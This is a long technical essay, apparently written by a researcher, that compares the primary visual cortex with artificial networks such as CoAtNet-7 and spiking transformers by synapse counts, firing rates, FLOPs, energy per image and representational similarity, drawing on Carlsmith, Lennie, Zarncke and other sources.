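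Energy limits the average firing rate more tightly. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex had enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose values that all understated the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gave these energy estimates the most weight and adopted a range of 0.1 to 1.

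Recordings give higher rates partly because the older recording method selected the fastest-firing neurons. Levenstein and Okun (2022) explain in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that, until 10 or 15 years earlier, researchers usually pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up vigorous spiking. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of the electrode's tip, so the need to search suggested that most were quiet. Some researchers even proposed that over 90% of cortical neurons were silent.

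Juxtacellular recording, which places a glass pipette against a single cell, avoids much of this bias. These recordings confirmed that most neurons fire slowly, but not that most are silent. In one study of the cortical area that processes touch from a rodent's whiskers, only 14 of 106 neurons fired less than once every 100 seconds.

Firing rates also vary widely between neurons. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that rates in the primary auditory cortex of rats follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. A few neurons fire far more often than the rest, so the mean of a small sample can be far from the true mean, depending on how many of those neurons it includes. Even the true mean gives the right number of synaptic events only if fast-firing neurons make about as many synapses as slow-firing ones.

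### Operations in V1 and in CoAtNet-7

At 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second, V1's 280 billion to 2.8 trillion synapses handle 28 billion to 2.8 trillion synaptic events per second.

CoAtNet-7 computes densely, applying its weights to every part of the image whether or not anything of interest is there. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* assumes ten images a second, and at that speed CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If one synaptic event counts as one FLOP, that is between 9 and 930 times as much arithmetic as V1 does. But whether a network appears to do more arithmetic than V1 depends on which network is chosen. EfficientNet-B2, the smaller classifier that Carlsmith used, needs only 10^10 FLOP/s at the same speed, which is below V1's range.

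Two systems of equal stored size can perform very different numbers of operations per second. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5 billion parameters and performs about 10,000 FLOPs per parameter every second. A piece of cortex with 2.5 billion synapses would handle between 250 million and 2.5 billion synaptic events a second, or 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer operations.

Computation rates can also overlap when sizes differ. A language model with 14 billion parameters uses each weight about once per token, which takes 28 billion FLOPs, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The prefrontal cortex, with 1.3 billion neurons, has roughly 90 to 930 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. Yet its range of 1.3 × 10^11 to 1.3 × 10^13 synaptic events per second includes the model's rate. This is weak evidence that the model and the prefrontal cortex are equivalent, because the range covers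 a factor of 100 and the model's speed depends on the computer.

### What one synaptic event is worth

The case for counting a synaptic event as one FLOP is that a computer can model it with a single addition. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. This needs no multiplication because a spike is either there or not. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, since by one estimate a neuron's voltage has only 6 to 7 bits of resolution.

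A spike affects the receiving cell over some 20 milliseconds, as channels open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike to model this time course. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to leave room for other complications. He thought the randomness of synapses, which often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, would add few FLOPs, because drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes little compute.

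He also assumed that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second, however rarely its neuron fires. Even a simulation that skips idle synapses may have to check every millisecond whether each neuron should fire. Izhikevich's two-equation neuron model takes 13 FLOPs per check.

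| What the count includes | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| V1, one FLOP per synaptic event | 2.8 × 10^10 to 2.8 × 10^12 |
| V1, 100 FLOPs per synaptic event | 2.8 × 10^12 to 2.8 × 10^14 |
| V1, firing decisions only, Izhikevich's model | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| V1, every synapse updated every millisecond | 2.8 × 10^14 to 2.8 × 10^15 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ten images a second | 1 × 10^10 |
| CoAtNet-7, ten images a second | 2.6 × 10^13 |

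At 100 FLOPs per event, the estimated range for V1's compute includes CoAtNet-7's. Updating every V1 synapse every millisecond would take 11 to 110 times as much compute as CoAtNet-7, but that count reflects an inefficient way of simulating the brain more than the work the brain does.

An event could also count as less than one FLOP, because a spike is all or nothing, while an artificial unit passes on a graded number. If the brain encodes information in firing rates, a neuron needs several spikes to send a graded value. Sending one of 16 levels takes 0 to 15 spikes, while an artificial network does the same job with one multiplication and one addition.

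A spike carries more information if its exact timing matters. A neuron that fires once within a tenth of a second can do so in any of 100 milliseconds, so the timing could carry up to 6.6 bits, compared with one bit for whether it fired at all. Some sensory systems use timing this precise, including the barn owl's system for locating sounds.

The main evidence against the brain relying on precise timing is that a neuron's spikes shift when the same stimulus is repeated. In a simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing a single spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of each one. Carlsmith guessed that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. If he is right, treating an event as one FLOP is more likely to overstate V1's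 signalling work than to understate it, though the extra computation in the table has the opposite effect.

### Networks that skip some of their weights

Artificial networks can be sparse, because many units output zero for any given input. Standard implementations still multiply weights by those zeros, though some newer chips skip them.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, measured what share of activations (the numbers that units pass on) were nonzero. The share was 12% to 34% in VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, and about 48% to 60% in transformers tested on language tasks. These networks stored activations in only one to four bits, which rounds small values down to zero. On one set of images, VGG16's share rose from 12% to 27% when activations could take nine levels instead of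 four. A network with finer activations would therefore have fewer zeros to skip.

Mixture-of-experts models are designed to use only some of their weights for each token. In each layer, they replace the small network that follows attention with several networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token, so it processes each token with 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters, or 28%. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, uses 37 billion of 671 billion, or 5.5%.

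For such a model, P in the four-step calculation could be either the number of parameters stored or the number used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. The stored total is the one to compare with synapses, because the brain also keeps synapses it is not using at the moment. The number used for each token determines the FLOPs.

At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, about 1% to 10% of V1's synapses receive a spike during the tenth of a second allotted to one image. DeepSeek-V3's 5.5% falls in this range, but V1's share depends on the length of the period. The pattern of sparsity also differs, because DeepSeek-V3's router switches whole blocks of weights on or off, and the model uses every weight in the chosen blocks.

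### Spiking versions of vision transformers

Researchers have built transformers whose units communicate by spikes, partly in the hope of getting brain-like energy efficiency on specialised chips. Each unit keeps a running total that leaks over time, like the textbook neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues tested, and sends a 1 when the total reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The network processes an image over several time steps, often four, and each spike triggers only additions.

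These networks now classify photographs about as well as ordinary networks of similar size. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 83 million parameters in *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training*. The original vision transformer, with 86 million parameters, scores 77.9% according to *Spiking Vision Transformer with Saccadic Attention* (2025) and 79.7% according to *SpikeVideoFormer* (2025).

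The spiking network's lead of four to six points comes largely from better training. Yao and colleagues first trained their larger networks to fill in hidden parts of images. A similar method had already brought an ordinary 86-million-parameter transformer to 83.6% in 2021, less than half a point behind the spiking network. The spiking network also mixes convolution with attention, unlike the original vision transformer.

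Part of their success came from moving away from pure spikes. Yao and colleagues argued that an all-or-nothing signal is a basic flaw, because a unit sends the same spike whether its input barely crosses the threshold or far exceeds it. They let units send whole numbers during training, then replaced each number with that many spikes when running the finished network. The result is close to an ordinary network with coarsely rounded activations, so their similar performance is unsurprising.

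Networks that use spikes throughout training tend to be less accurate. *Spiking Transformer* (2025) reports 76.3% on ImageNet with 29.7 million parameters and 78.7% with 36 million. *Rethinking Attention Locality in Spiking Transformers* (2026) reports that changing the attention in the existing Spikingformer design raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 78.6%. Yao and colleagues had reached 78.5% with 10 million parameters.

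Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, tested how much these networks rely on attention. They fixed the weights that make queries and keys at random values in three spiking transformers and retrained the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, two of them lost less than 0.35 percentage points of accuracy and the third improved slightly, while an ordinary transformer lost 2.4 points. Accuracy depended mostly on the convolutional layers that prepare the image. Cutting those from four to one lowered the accuracy of one network, Spikformer, from 95% to 78%.

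They also compared ways of turning pictures into spikes. The best method gave the network the full, unspiked picture at every time step. Encoding brightness in the rate or timing of spikes, as nerves do, lowered the three networks' accuracy by 9 to 13 points. Spiking transformers are therefore a poor guide to what the cortex can do with its spikes, since the most accurate ones take in images much as ordinary networks do.

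### Whether spikes save energy

Claims that spiking networks use far less energy are often based on counts of arithmetic operations. *Learning Scalable Temporal Representations in Spiking Neural Networks Without Labels* (2025) estimates that its network's arithmetic uses less than 1/136 of the energy used by an equivalent ordinary network's. It assumes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each multiplication and addition of 32-bit numbers, and 0.1 for each addition triggered by a spike. That assumption accounts for a factor of 31, and the rest comes from doing fewer operations. *LongSpike* (2026) uses the same kind of count but calls it a "theoretical proxy", since actual consumption depends on the hardware.

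Arithmetic can account for a tiny part of the energy a spiking network uses. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that synaptic operations use only 1% of the energy in a spiking version of VGG16. Most of the rest goes to moving weights and the units' running totals to and from memory. In that case, it hardly matters that additions use less energy than multiplications, and spiking helps mainly when silent units let the chip skip work.

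Defenders reply that spiking networks also use memory more efficiently. *Learning Scalable Temporal Representations in Spiking Neural Networks Without Labels* argues that a chip can keep weights nearby, reuse them across time steps, and read only the few units that fired. But ordinary networks can also reuse data and skip zeros, and *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues that a fair comparison must allow them to.

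Shen and colleagues estimated the energy used by three versions of one transformer, each with 29.7 million parameters. The quantised version stores its activations in fewer bits.

| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Ordinary, quantised | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking version uses 60% less energy than the 32-bit one but 4% more than the quantised one. Its memory use is high because it must keep a precise running total for every unit and update it at each time step. The 4% difference is too small to mean much in a calculation of this kind, but the comparison with the quantised version shows that most of the apparent saving comes from measuring spikes against an unnecessarily precise network.

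Yan and colleagues made the comparison stricter by giving each spiking network a "twin", an ordinary network with the same structure and weights. Over T time steps a spiking unit can fire between 0 and T times, so the twin needs only enough bits to store T + 1 levels. With five time steps, and assuming that 80% of the twin's activations are zero, the spiking network used less energy only if its units fired in fewer than about 5.7% of the steps. This threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% when the researchers raised or lowered the energy needed to move data by half.

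Few of their spiking networks fell below the threshold. A spiking VGG16 used about as much energy as its twin at three time steps and more than twice as much at seven. The spiking transformers fired in 30% or more of the time steps in nearly every test. A spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, used about 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. It needed 15 time steps to convey what the twin sent in four bits, or 3.75 steps per bit.

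Two changes favoured spikes. When each active unit fired only once and its timing carried the value, the spiking VGG16 used less energy in 7 of 12 tests. Reducing the energy needed to send a single spike across the chip had an even larger effect. In the standard setting, moving one bit as a separate spike took 12 times as much energy as moving it in bulk, and the spiking network used less energy overall in only 1 of 12 tests. When moving a bit took the same energy either way, the spiking network used less in all 12.

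These results come from calculations, not from measurements on chips. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) notes that hardware measurements can differ greatly from simple operation counts, and derives its own limits on a network's width, depth and firing rate within which spikes save energy. Both sides accept that very sparse firing on suitable hardware can save energy, so they disagree mostly about which conditions are realistic.

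The cortex meets those conditions much better than the artificial spiking networks. If V1 spends a tenth of a second on an image and a model divides that into five steps, a neuron firing 0.1 to 1 times a second is active in 0.2% to 2% of the steps. That is below even the strictest version of Yan and colleagues' threshold, and their spiking transformers fired at least 15 times as often. The brain also stores each synapse's strength at the synapse, so it does not have to fetch that value from a separate memory when a spike arrives. The poor results of spiking networks on digital chips are therefore little reason to doubt that spikes save energy in the brain.

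## What 20 watts and 300 watts measure

The whole human brain uses about 20 watts, but most of it is not working on the task being compared. The figure of about 300 watts for a neural network is the maximum rating of one graphics chip from an earlier generation, built for the arithmetic that networks do, and it excludes the rest of the computer. People often compare the two figures to show that the brain is far more efficient, and sometimes to argue that artificial networks are larger than they need to be. A watt is one joule per second, so comparing the energy used on a task also requires knowing how long the brain and the chip each take.

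### Whole brains and single chips

The 20-watt figure comes from the brain's glucose use. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for young adults, and burning that much glucose releases about 20 joules a second. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*.

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's 20-watt power use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a laboratory's review that compared brain scans of people at rest and people doing tasks. The brain used only about 5% more energy during tasks, or about one extra watt. An estimate of the power used for a task can therefore include all 20 watts, the share used by the brain areas involved, or only the extra watt, and the results differ by up to a factor of 20.

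Chips raise similar problems. Cadieu and colleagues noted in 2014 that fast graphics chips drew 200 to 350 watts when busy and 100 to 125 when idle, so a third or more of the power could be unrelated to the task. Nvidia rated its 2017 V100 at 300 watts, and rates the 2022 H100 at up to 700 and the later Blackwell chips at 1,000 or more. A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,275 watts per chip, because the processors, memory and fans also need power. Cooling the building typically adds another 10% to 50%.

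Accelerators usually handle many requests at once, so only part of the power should be attributed to each request. The best network in Cadieu and colleagues' comparison processed images in batches of 128, which took 8.4 seconds, or about 65 milliseconds per image.

### Energy per image

Cadieu and colleagues concluded that the macaque ventral stream was about 400 times as energy-efficient as the deep networks of the time. They took the macaque brain to be a tenth the size of the human brain, and the ventral stream to be a quarter of the macaque brain. That gives the ventral stream a fortieth of the human brain's 20 watts, or 0.5 watts, which they compared with a chip drawing 200 watts.

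This ratio compares power, not energy per image. Running at 200 to 350 watts for 65 milliseconds, the network used 13 to 23 joules. The ventral stream uses 0.05 joules in the 100 milliseconds for which the macaques saw each picture, so the network used 260 to 460 times as much. If the ventral stream instead spends 200 to 250 milliseconds on each picture, the typical time between eye movements, the ratio falls to 100 to 230. All of these ratios fit the two to three orders of magnitude that Cadieu and colleagues gave as a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

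*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes the same kind of comparison for V1. Zarncke assigned V1 0.18 watts, based on its share of the brain's volume. He estimated that CoAtNet-7 uses 13 watts to classify ten images a second, assuming a chip that performs 2 trillion FLOPs per joule. At that rate, the network uses 1.3 joules per image and V1 uses 0.018, a ratio of about 70.

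V1's share of the brain's power is also uncertain. The next table keeps Zarncke's 280 million neurons and 11 cubic centimetres for V1 and changes only how the energy is divided.

| Basis for V1's power | Watts | CoAtNet-7's 13 W as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all neurons in the brain | 0.065 | 200 |
| Share of cortical neurons | 0.13 | 100 |
| Share of brain volume (Zarncke) | 0.18 | 72 |
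| Average glucose use of cortex, at rest | 0.2 | 63 |
| The same, raised by half for rich visual input | 0.3 | 42 |

The first row is the least reliable. It divides the brain's power equally among all its neurons, which gives V1 too little, because most of those neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum that use far less energy than cortical neurons. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated that a rat granule cell uses 1.3 × 10^8 molecules of ATP, which supplies energy inside cells, per second on signalling. BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms* lists an earlier figure of 3.3 × 10^9 for a neuron in the rat's neocortex, about 25 times as much.

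Dividing the cortex's power among cortical neurons works better. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. Total glucose use grew in proportion to the number of neurons within the cortex, and separately within the cerebellum. Lennie attributed 44% of the brain's energy to the neocortex, or 8.8 watts for 19 billion neurons, which is a little under half a billionth of a watt per neuron.

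The approximate counts from the Stanford lecture add up to 477 million neurons in the macaque ventral stream. At the same rate, those neurons would use about 0.22 watts, less than half of Cadieu and colleagues' figure of 0.5 watts. They had deliberately used a high estimate of the ventral stream's size, so the gap in efficiency may have been twice as wide as they calculated.

The last two rows of the table use tissue measurements. Lennie cites an average of 0.4 micromoles of glucose per gram of cortex per minute, which gives 0.2 watts for 11 grams. He also cites scans in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to flickering patterns. The best estimate for a working V1 is probably 0.2 to 0.3 watts, so Zarncke's 0.18 is reasonable.

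These figures exclude the energy used to train the network, but the brain's 20 watts includes the energy used for learning. At Zarncke's 2 trillion FLOPs per joule, the 2 × 10^23 FLOPs that trained CoAtNet-7 would take 10^11 joules, or about 28,000 kilowatt-hours. Over 18 years, V1 uses about 28 kilowatt-hours at 0.18 watts, and a whole brain uses about 3,200. The gap between the network and V1 is about 1,000-fold for learning, compared with about 70-fold for use. But a developer can copy a network after training it once, whereas every person has to learn to see.

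### One network on several chips

Zarncke's 13 watts was an assumption about chips, and the energy estimate for the same network depends on the chip. Carlsmith puts the V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, CoAtNet-7's 2.6 trillion FLOPs would take 26 milliseconds and, at 300 watts, 7.8 joules. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it would need about 1.8 joules at 700 watts. The network would therefore use about 430 times as much energy per image as V1 on the V100 and 100 times as much on the H100, with the same 2.5 billion parameters. These energy figures are best cases, because chips rarely reach their peak speed.

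Measurements of real models show the same effect. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured the energy that a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, uses on small computers. It compared the energy used for requests with and without an image, stopping the model after one token, and took the difference as the energy needed to process the image.

| Computer and processor | Joules per image | Multiple of V1's 0.018 J |
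|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, ordinary processor | 18.64 | 1,000 |
| Raspberry Pi, neural accelerator | 6.54 | 360 |
| Nvidia Orin, ordinary processor | 18.42 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia Orin, graphics chip | 7.40 | 410 |

Moving the work from the ordinary processor to the accelerator cut the energy by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9. The model's parameter count did not change, so estimating its size from these ratios would have wrongly suggested that it had shrunk.

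The comparison favors V1 because the vision-language model does more, encoding the whole picture and preparing to generate text about it. The model's energy use also rises with the size of the picture. Each extra image token added about 5 millijoules on the two accelerators, so dividing a picture into 1,000 more tokens would add about 5 joules without adding any parameters.

Most of the energy went into writing the answer. On the Pi's accelerator, a request with an image that stopped after one token used about a quarter of the energy of a full answer of about 119 tokens, which implies about 64 joules for the full answer. A person would need about 36 seconds to speak an answer of roughly the same length, 90 words. In that time the whole brain uses about 720 joules, and the extra 5% for an active task is 36 joules. The Pi therefore uses either less than a tenth of a person's energy or almost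 twice as much, depending on how much of the brain's energy is counted. The answers may also differ in quality, which this comparison doesn't account for.

*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) helps explain why watts are a poor measure of a task. It tested five vision-language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a laptop graphics chip and a small Nvidia computer. The average power each model drew did not depend on the image's size or complexity, or on what the prompt asked. A harder request could therefore use more energy only by taking longer, which a figure in watts would not show.

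Energy use also depends on the network's design. *Energy-Efficient Vision Transformer Inference for Edge-AI Deployment* (Amanzhol and Park, 2025) compared 13 vision transformers on two chips. On one chip, a design that mixes convolution with attention used up to 53% less energy than a standard vision transformer. On the other, small networks trained to imitate larger ones scored best on a measure that combines accuracy with energy. The ranking of networks by efficiency can therefore depend on the chip.

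### Where the brain's energy goes

Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump ions (charged atoms) back across their membranes. Ions flow in when a neuron receives a signal or sends a spike, and some leak in all the time. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy each process takes from anatomical and physiological data on rodents. They assigned 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of transmitter on receiving cells, and 13% to maintaining the resting potential, the voltage across a silent neuron's membrane.

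Later work changed these shares. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, based on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, that a spike lets in four times as many sodium ions as it needs. Recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only about 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth and colleagues redid the budget with this number and got 21% for spikes, 50% for receiving cells and 20% for resting potentials. A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, also reports that spikes take less energy than the older budgets assumed, and that recycling the packets of transmitter at synapses may take more.

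These percentages cover only signalling. Cells also use energy to replace proteins and move materials, and Howarth and colleagues estimate that this housekeeping takes 25% to 50% of the total.

Lennie extended Attwell and Laughlin's method to the larger neurons of the human cortex. The neocortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. Half supports work unrelated to signalling, and maintaining resting potentials in neurons and their supporting cells takes most of the rest. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause. Each spike needs 2.2 × 10^9 for this, mostly because it affects thousands of synapses. Dividing the remaining ATP by the amount needed per spike and by 19 billion neurons gives Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Applying the squid correction to his figures would raise this to about 0.22, still near the bottom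 of Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1.

This energy budget allows only one neuron in 312 to fire strongly, at 50 spikes a second, at any moment. Spiking and the processes associated with it use only about 13% of the neocortex's power, or a little over one watt. The other 87% keeps the tissue ready to respond, so a brain area's power use reflects how much tissue it contains more than how much work it is doing.

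*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the energy differently, between computing and sending the results to other neurons. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Both figures count energy in ATP, which is less than the energy in the glucose because cells lose some as heat when they make ATP.

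The split between computation and communication depends on what counts as computation and on uncertain inputs. In an earlier version of the estimate, Levy and Calvert (2020), *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, computation used twice as much energy, and communication used only about 20 times as much as computation. Howarth and colleagues' budget puts half of signalling energy in the receptors through which a neuron receives and combines its inputs. Counting all of that as computation would give a far larger share than Levy and Calvert's 3%. The 0.1 watts is therefore a poor substitute for 20 watts in a comparison with a chip, unless the chip's figure also leaves out the energy for moving data.

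### Data movement on a chip

On a chip, too, moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from the chip designer Bill Dally and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, so the energy grows with distance. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* estimates about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, and notes that newer chips reduce this only slightly. At that rate, moving a 32-bit number one millimetre takes as much energy as 160 additions.

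If a chip fetches each of CoAtNet-7's 2.5 billion weights from memory once per image, at 0.65 nanojoules per weight, the fetching takes about 1.6 joules, more than Zarncke's estimate for the entire network. The 1.3 trillion additions take about 0.03 joules. Multiplications and the movement of intermediate results would raise the total. If the chip processes 128 images together, it can fetch the weights once for the whole batch, which takes about 0.013 joules per image. The energy per image therefore depends heavily on how many images the chip processes together, which is unrelated to how hard each image is to recognise.

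The brain can't save energy this way, because each person sees one scene at a time. But it doesn't fetch weights from a separate memory. It uses its communication energy for signals, which are rare, and for the long fibres that carry them.

### Inferring model size from energy

V1's 0.18 watts is enough to maintain trillions of synapses, although scaling by power would make V1 about 70 times smaller than CoAtNet-7, with the equivalent of 35 million parameters. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 5,000 to 9,000 molecules of glucose a second, or about 3 × 10^-14 watts. At that rate, 0.18 watts supports 4 to 8 trillion synapses, or 1,700 to 3,100 for each of CoAtNet-7's parameters. This estimate is above the 0.28 to 2.8 trillion synapses used for V1 in earlier comparisons, and it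 is probably too high, since the same rate gives the whole cortex about 270 trillion synapses, while Pakkenberg counted 150 trillion. Even if the estimate were halved, V1 would have hundreds of synapses for each of the network's parameters.

V1 can have more connections and use less power because each synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spike a second. If all of a synapse's energy goes to its spikes, each spike takes 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules. Zarncke's figure of 2 trillion FLOPs per joule is 0.5 picojoules per FLOP. On these rough figures, the two systems use broadly similar energy per operation. The gap in power comes mostly from the number of operations, which suggests that V1 uses less power because it is less active, not because it is a smaller model.

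The argument that the energy gap shows machine networks are oversized has slightly more support. On the same chip, a network that uses less energy for the same job usually does less unnecessary arithmetic. But at Zarncke's rate, running EfficientNet-B2, the small classifier Carlsmith used, ten times a second takes only 0.005 watts. V1 uses 36 times as much power, so the same argument would imply that the cortex is oversized.

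Even on one chip, energy use tracks the amount of arithmetic more closely than the number of parameters. EfficientDet-D7, the object-detection network, has 1/48 as many parameters as CoAtNet-7 but would use 1/8 as much energy per image.

Energy limits may partly determine the number of connections in the brain. Levy and Calvert calculated how many synaptic signals a neuron should receive before firing in order to process the most information per joule, and found that they had to include both computation and communication to predict the number. If they are right, there is no reason to give a chip that uses energy differently the same number of connections.

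Carlsmith considered a more careful way to use the brain's power, which he called the limit method. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs no more operations than that. Carlsmith thought the brain's requirements were unlikely to exceed such a limit, though he did not consider the method airtight. The limit is also extremely loose, since Levy and Calvert estimated that neurons use about 10^8 times more energy than the physical ideal. It doesn't limit the number of parameters, because Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for storing a bit.

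## Whether cortex and networks form the same representations

The ratio of a network's parameters to V1's neurons is most informative if the two compute the same features, because it then compares two implementations of one function and shows roughly how many parameters can stand in for a neuron. If the network reaches similar answers through different features, the ratio may still indicate how large a machine must be to do the job, but it gives little reason to expect the same ratio in another part of the cortex.

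Networks and the visual cortex share features, especially simple ones such as edges. But once a network is moderately large, its similarity to the cortex hardly depends on its size, so an estimator can't use similarity to choose which network to divide by.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers show the same pictures to an animal or person and to a network, then compare the recorded brain activity with the activity of the network's units. The pattern of activity a picture produces is its representation, and brain alignment is a score of how well the two sets of patterns correspond.

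Linear prediction reconstructs each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units. Suppose a layer has two units and researchers have recorded one neuron.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron's spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Truck | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bus (not used for fitting) | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Giving both units a weight of 1 predicts the first three responses exactly. For the bus, the same weights predict 9 spikes, but the actual response is 7. Real studies fit the weights on hundreds or thousands of pictures and report how well the predictions match the responses to new pictures, usually for the layer that predicts best.

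Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network without matching units to neurons. For each pair of pictures, researchers calculate how different the brain's two patterns of activity are, then do the same for the network. Suppose the differences in the brain are 0.2 for car and truck, 0.9 for car and apple, and 0.8 for truck and apple, and in the network they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The two lists have a correlation of 0.96, because in both systems the apple differs more from the vehicles than the vehicles differ from each other. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, built such lists from brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs, which make 132,355 pairs.

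Linear prediction does not penalize extra features, so a network could compute many features that V1 does not and still predict V1 perfectly. The fitting also adds weights that belong to neither the brain nor the network. Predicting 102 neurons, each from 1,000 units, takes 102,000 such weights in total. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not compare individual neurons, so two areas can get a high score even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

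We can't work out the size of a network from either measure. If we copy every unit in a layer, the layer doubles in size, but the correlations between its patterns stay the same, and weighted sums of its units can't predict anything new.

The choice of measure also affects which network looks most like a brain. In *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared 81 networks with three sets of recordings from mice and macaques, using linear prediction, RSA and a third measure. No network scored highest on all three measures in any of the datasets.

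### Edge detectors and object features

V1's edge detectors, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in cats in 1962, have counterparts in the first layer of trained image classifiers. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Its designers did not specify what these filters should detect, but after training most of them respond to stripes or edges at one angle or to patches of colour.

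Later layers of vision networks resemble later areas of the visual cortex. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main findings. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained only on object recognition could predict responses across the macaque visual cortex, with the higher layers corresponding to IT. A year later Güçlü and van Gerven found a similar order in human brain scans, with early layers matching V1 to V3 and deeper layers matching V4 and a region that responds to whole objects. Cadieu and colleagues' finding that the best network of its time equalled their IT recordings also supports the comparison.

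The similarity between V1 and early layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because edges are useful for describing almost any photograph, and very different systems come to use them. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) compares how well several models predict the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and matching noise. A fixed bank of hand-designed filters, covering four angles at five scales, predicted the responses substantially better than any of the trained networks. AlexNet, which has about 61 million parameters, did only modestly better after training than with random weights.

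The filter bank has almost no trainable parameters. If an estimator paired V1 with the model that best predicted its neurons in this comparison, P would be close to zero, and so would the estimate for the rest of the brain. Using the small networks that predict V1 and V4 neurons would also lower the estimate.

Yerxa and colleagues also tested how much linear prediction overstates a poor model's similarity to cortex. They limited the regression to between 5 and 1,000 network units for each neuron. In V1, the random network predicted neurons nearly as well as the trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units. With enough arbitrary features, the regression can fit almost any neuron, so a network can predict a neuron well even if none of its units resembles that neuron.

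### Brain alignment and model size

If brain alignment peaked at a particular network size, an estimator could use that size for P. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) looked for a relationship between size and alignment by training over 600 networks from scratch. They varied the size of the networks, the number of training images and the design, which included convolutional networks, transformers and a network with recurrence. The versions of one classifier ranged from a sixteenth of its normal width to four times that width.

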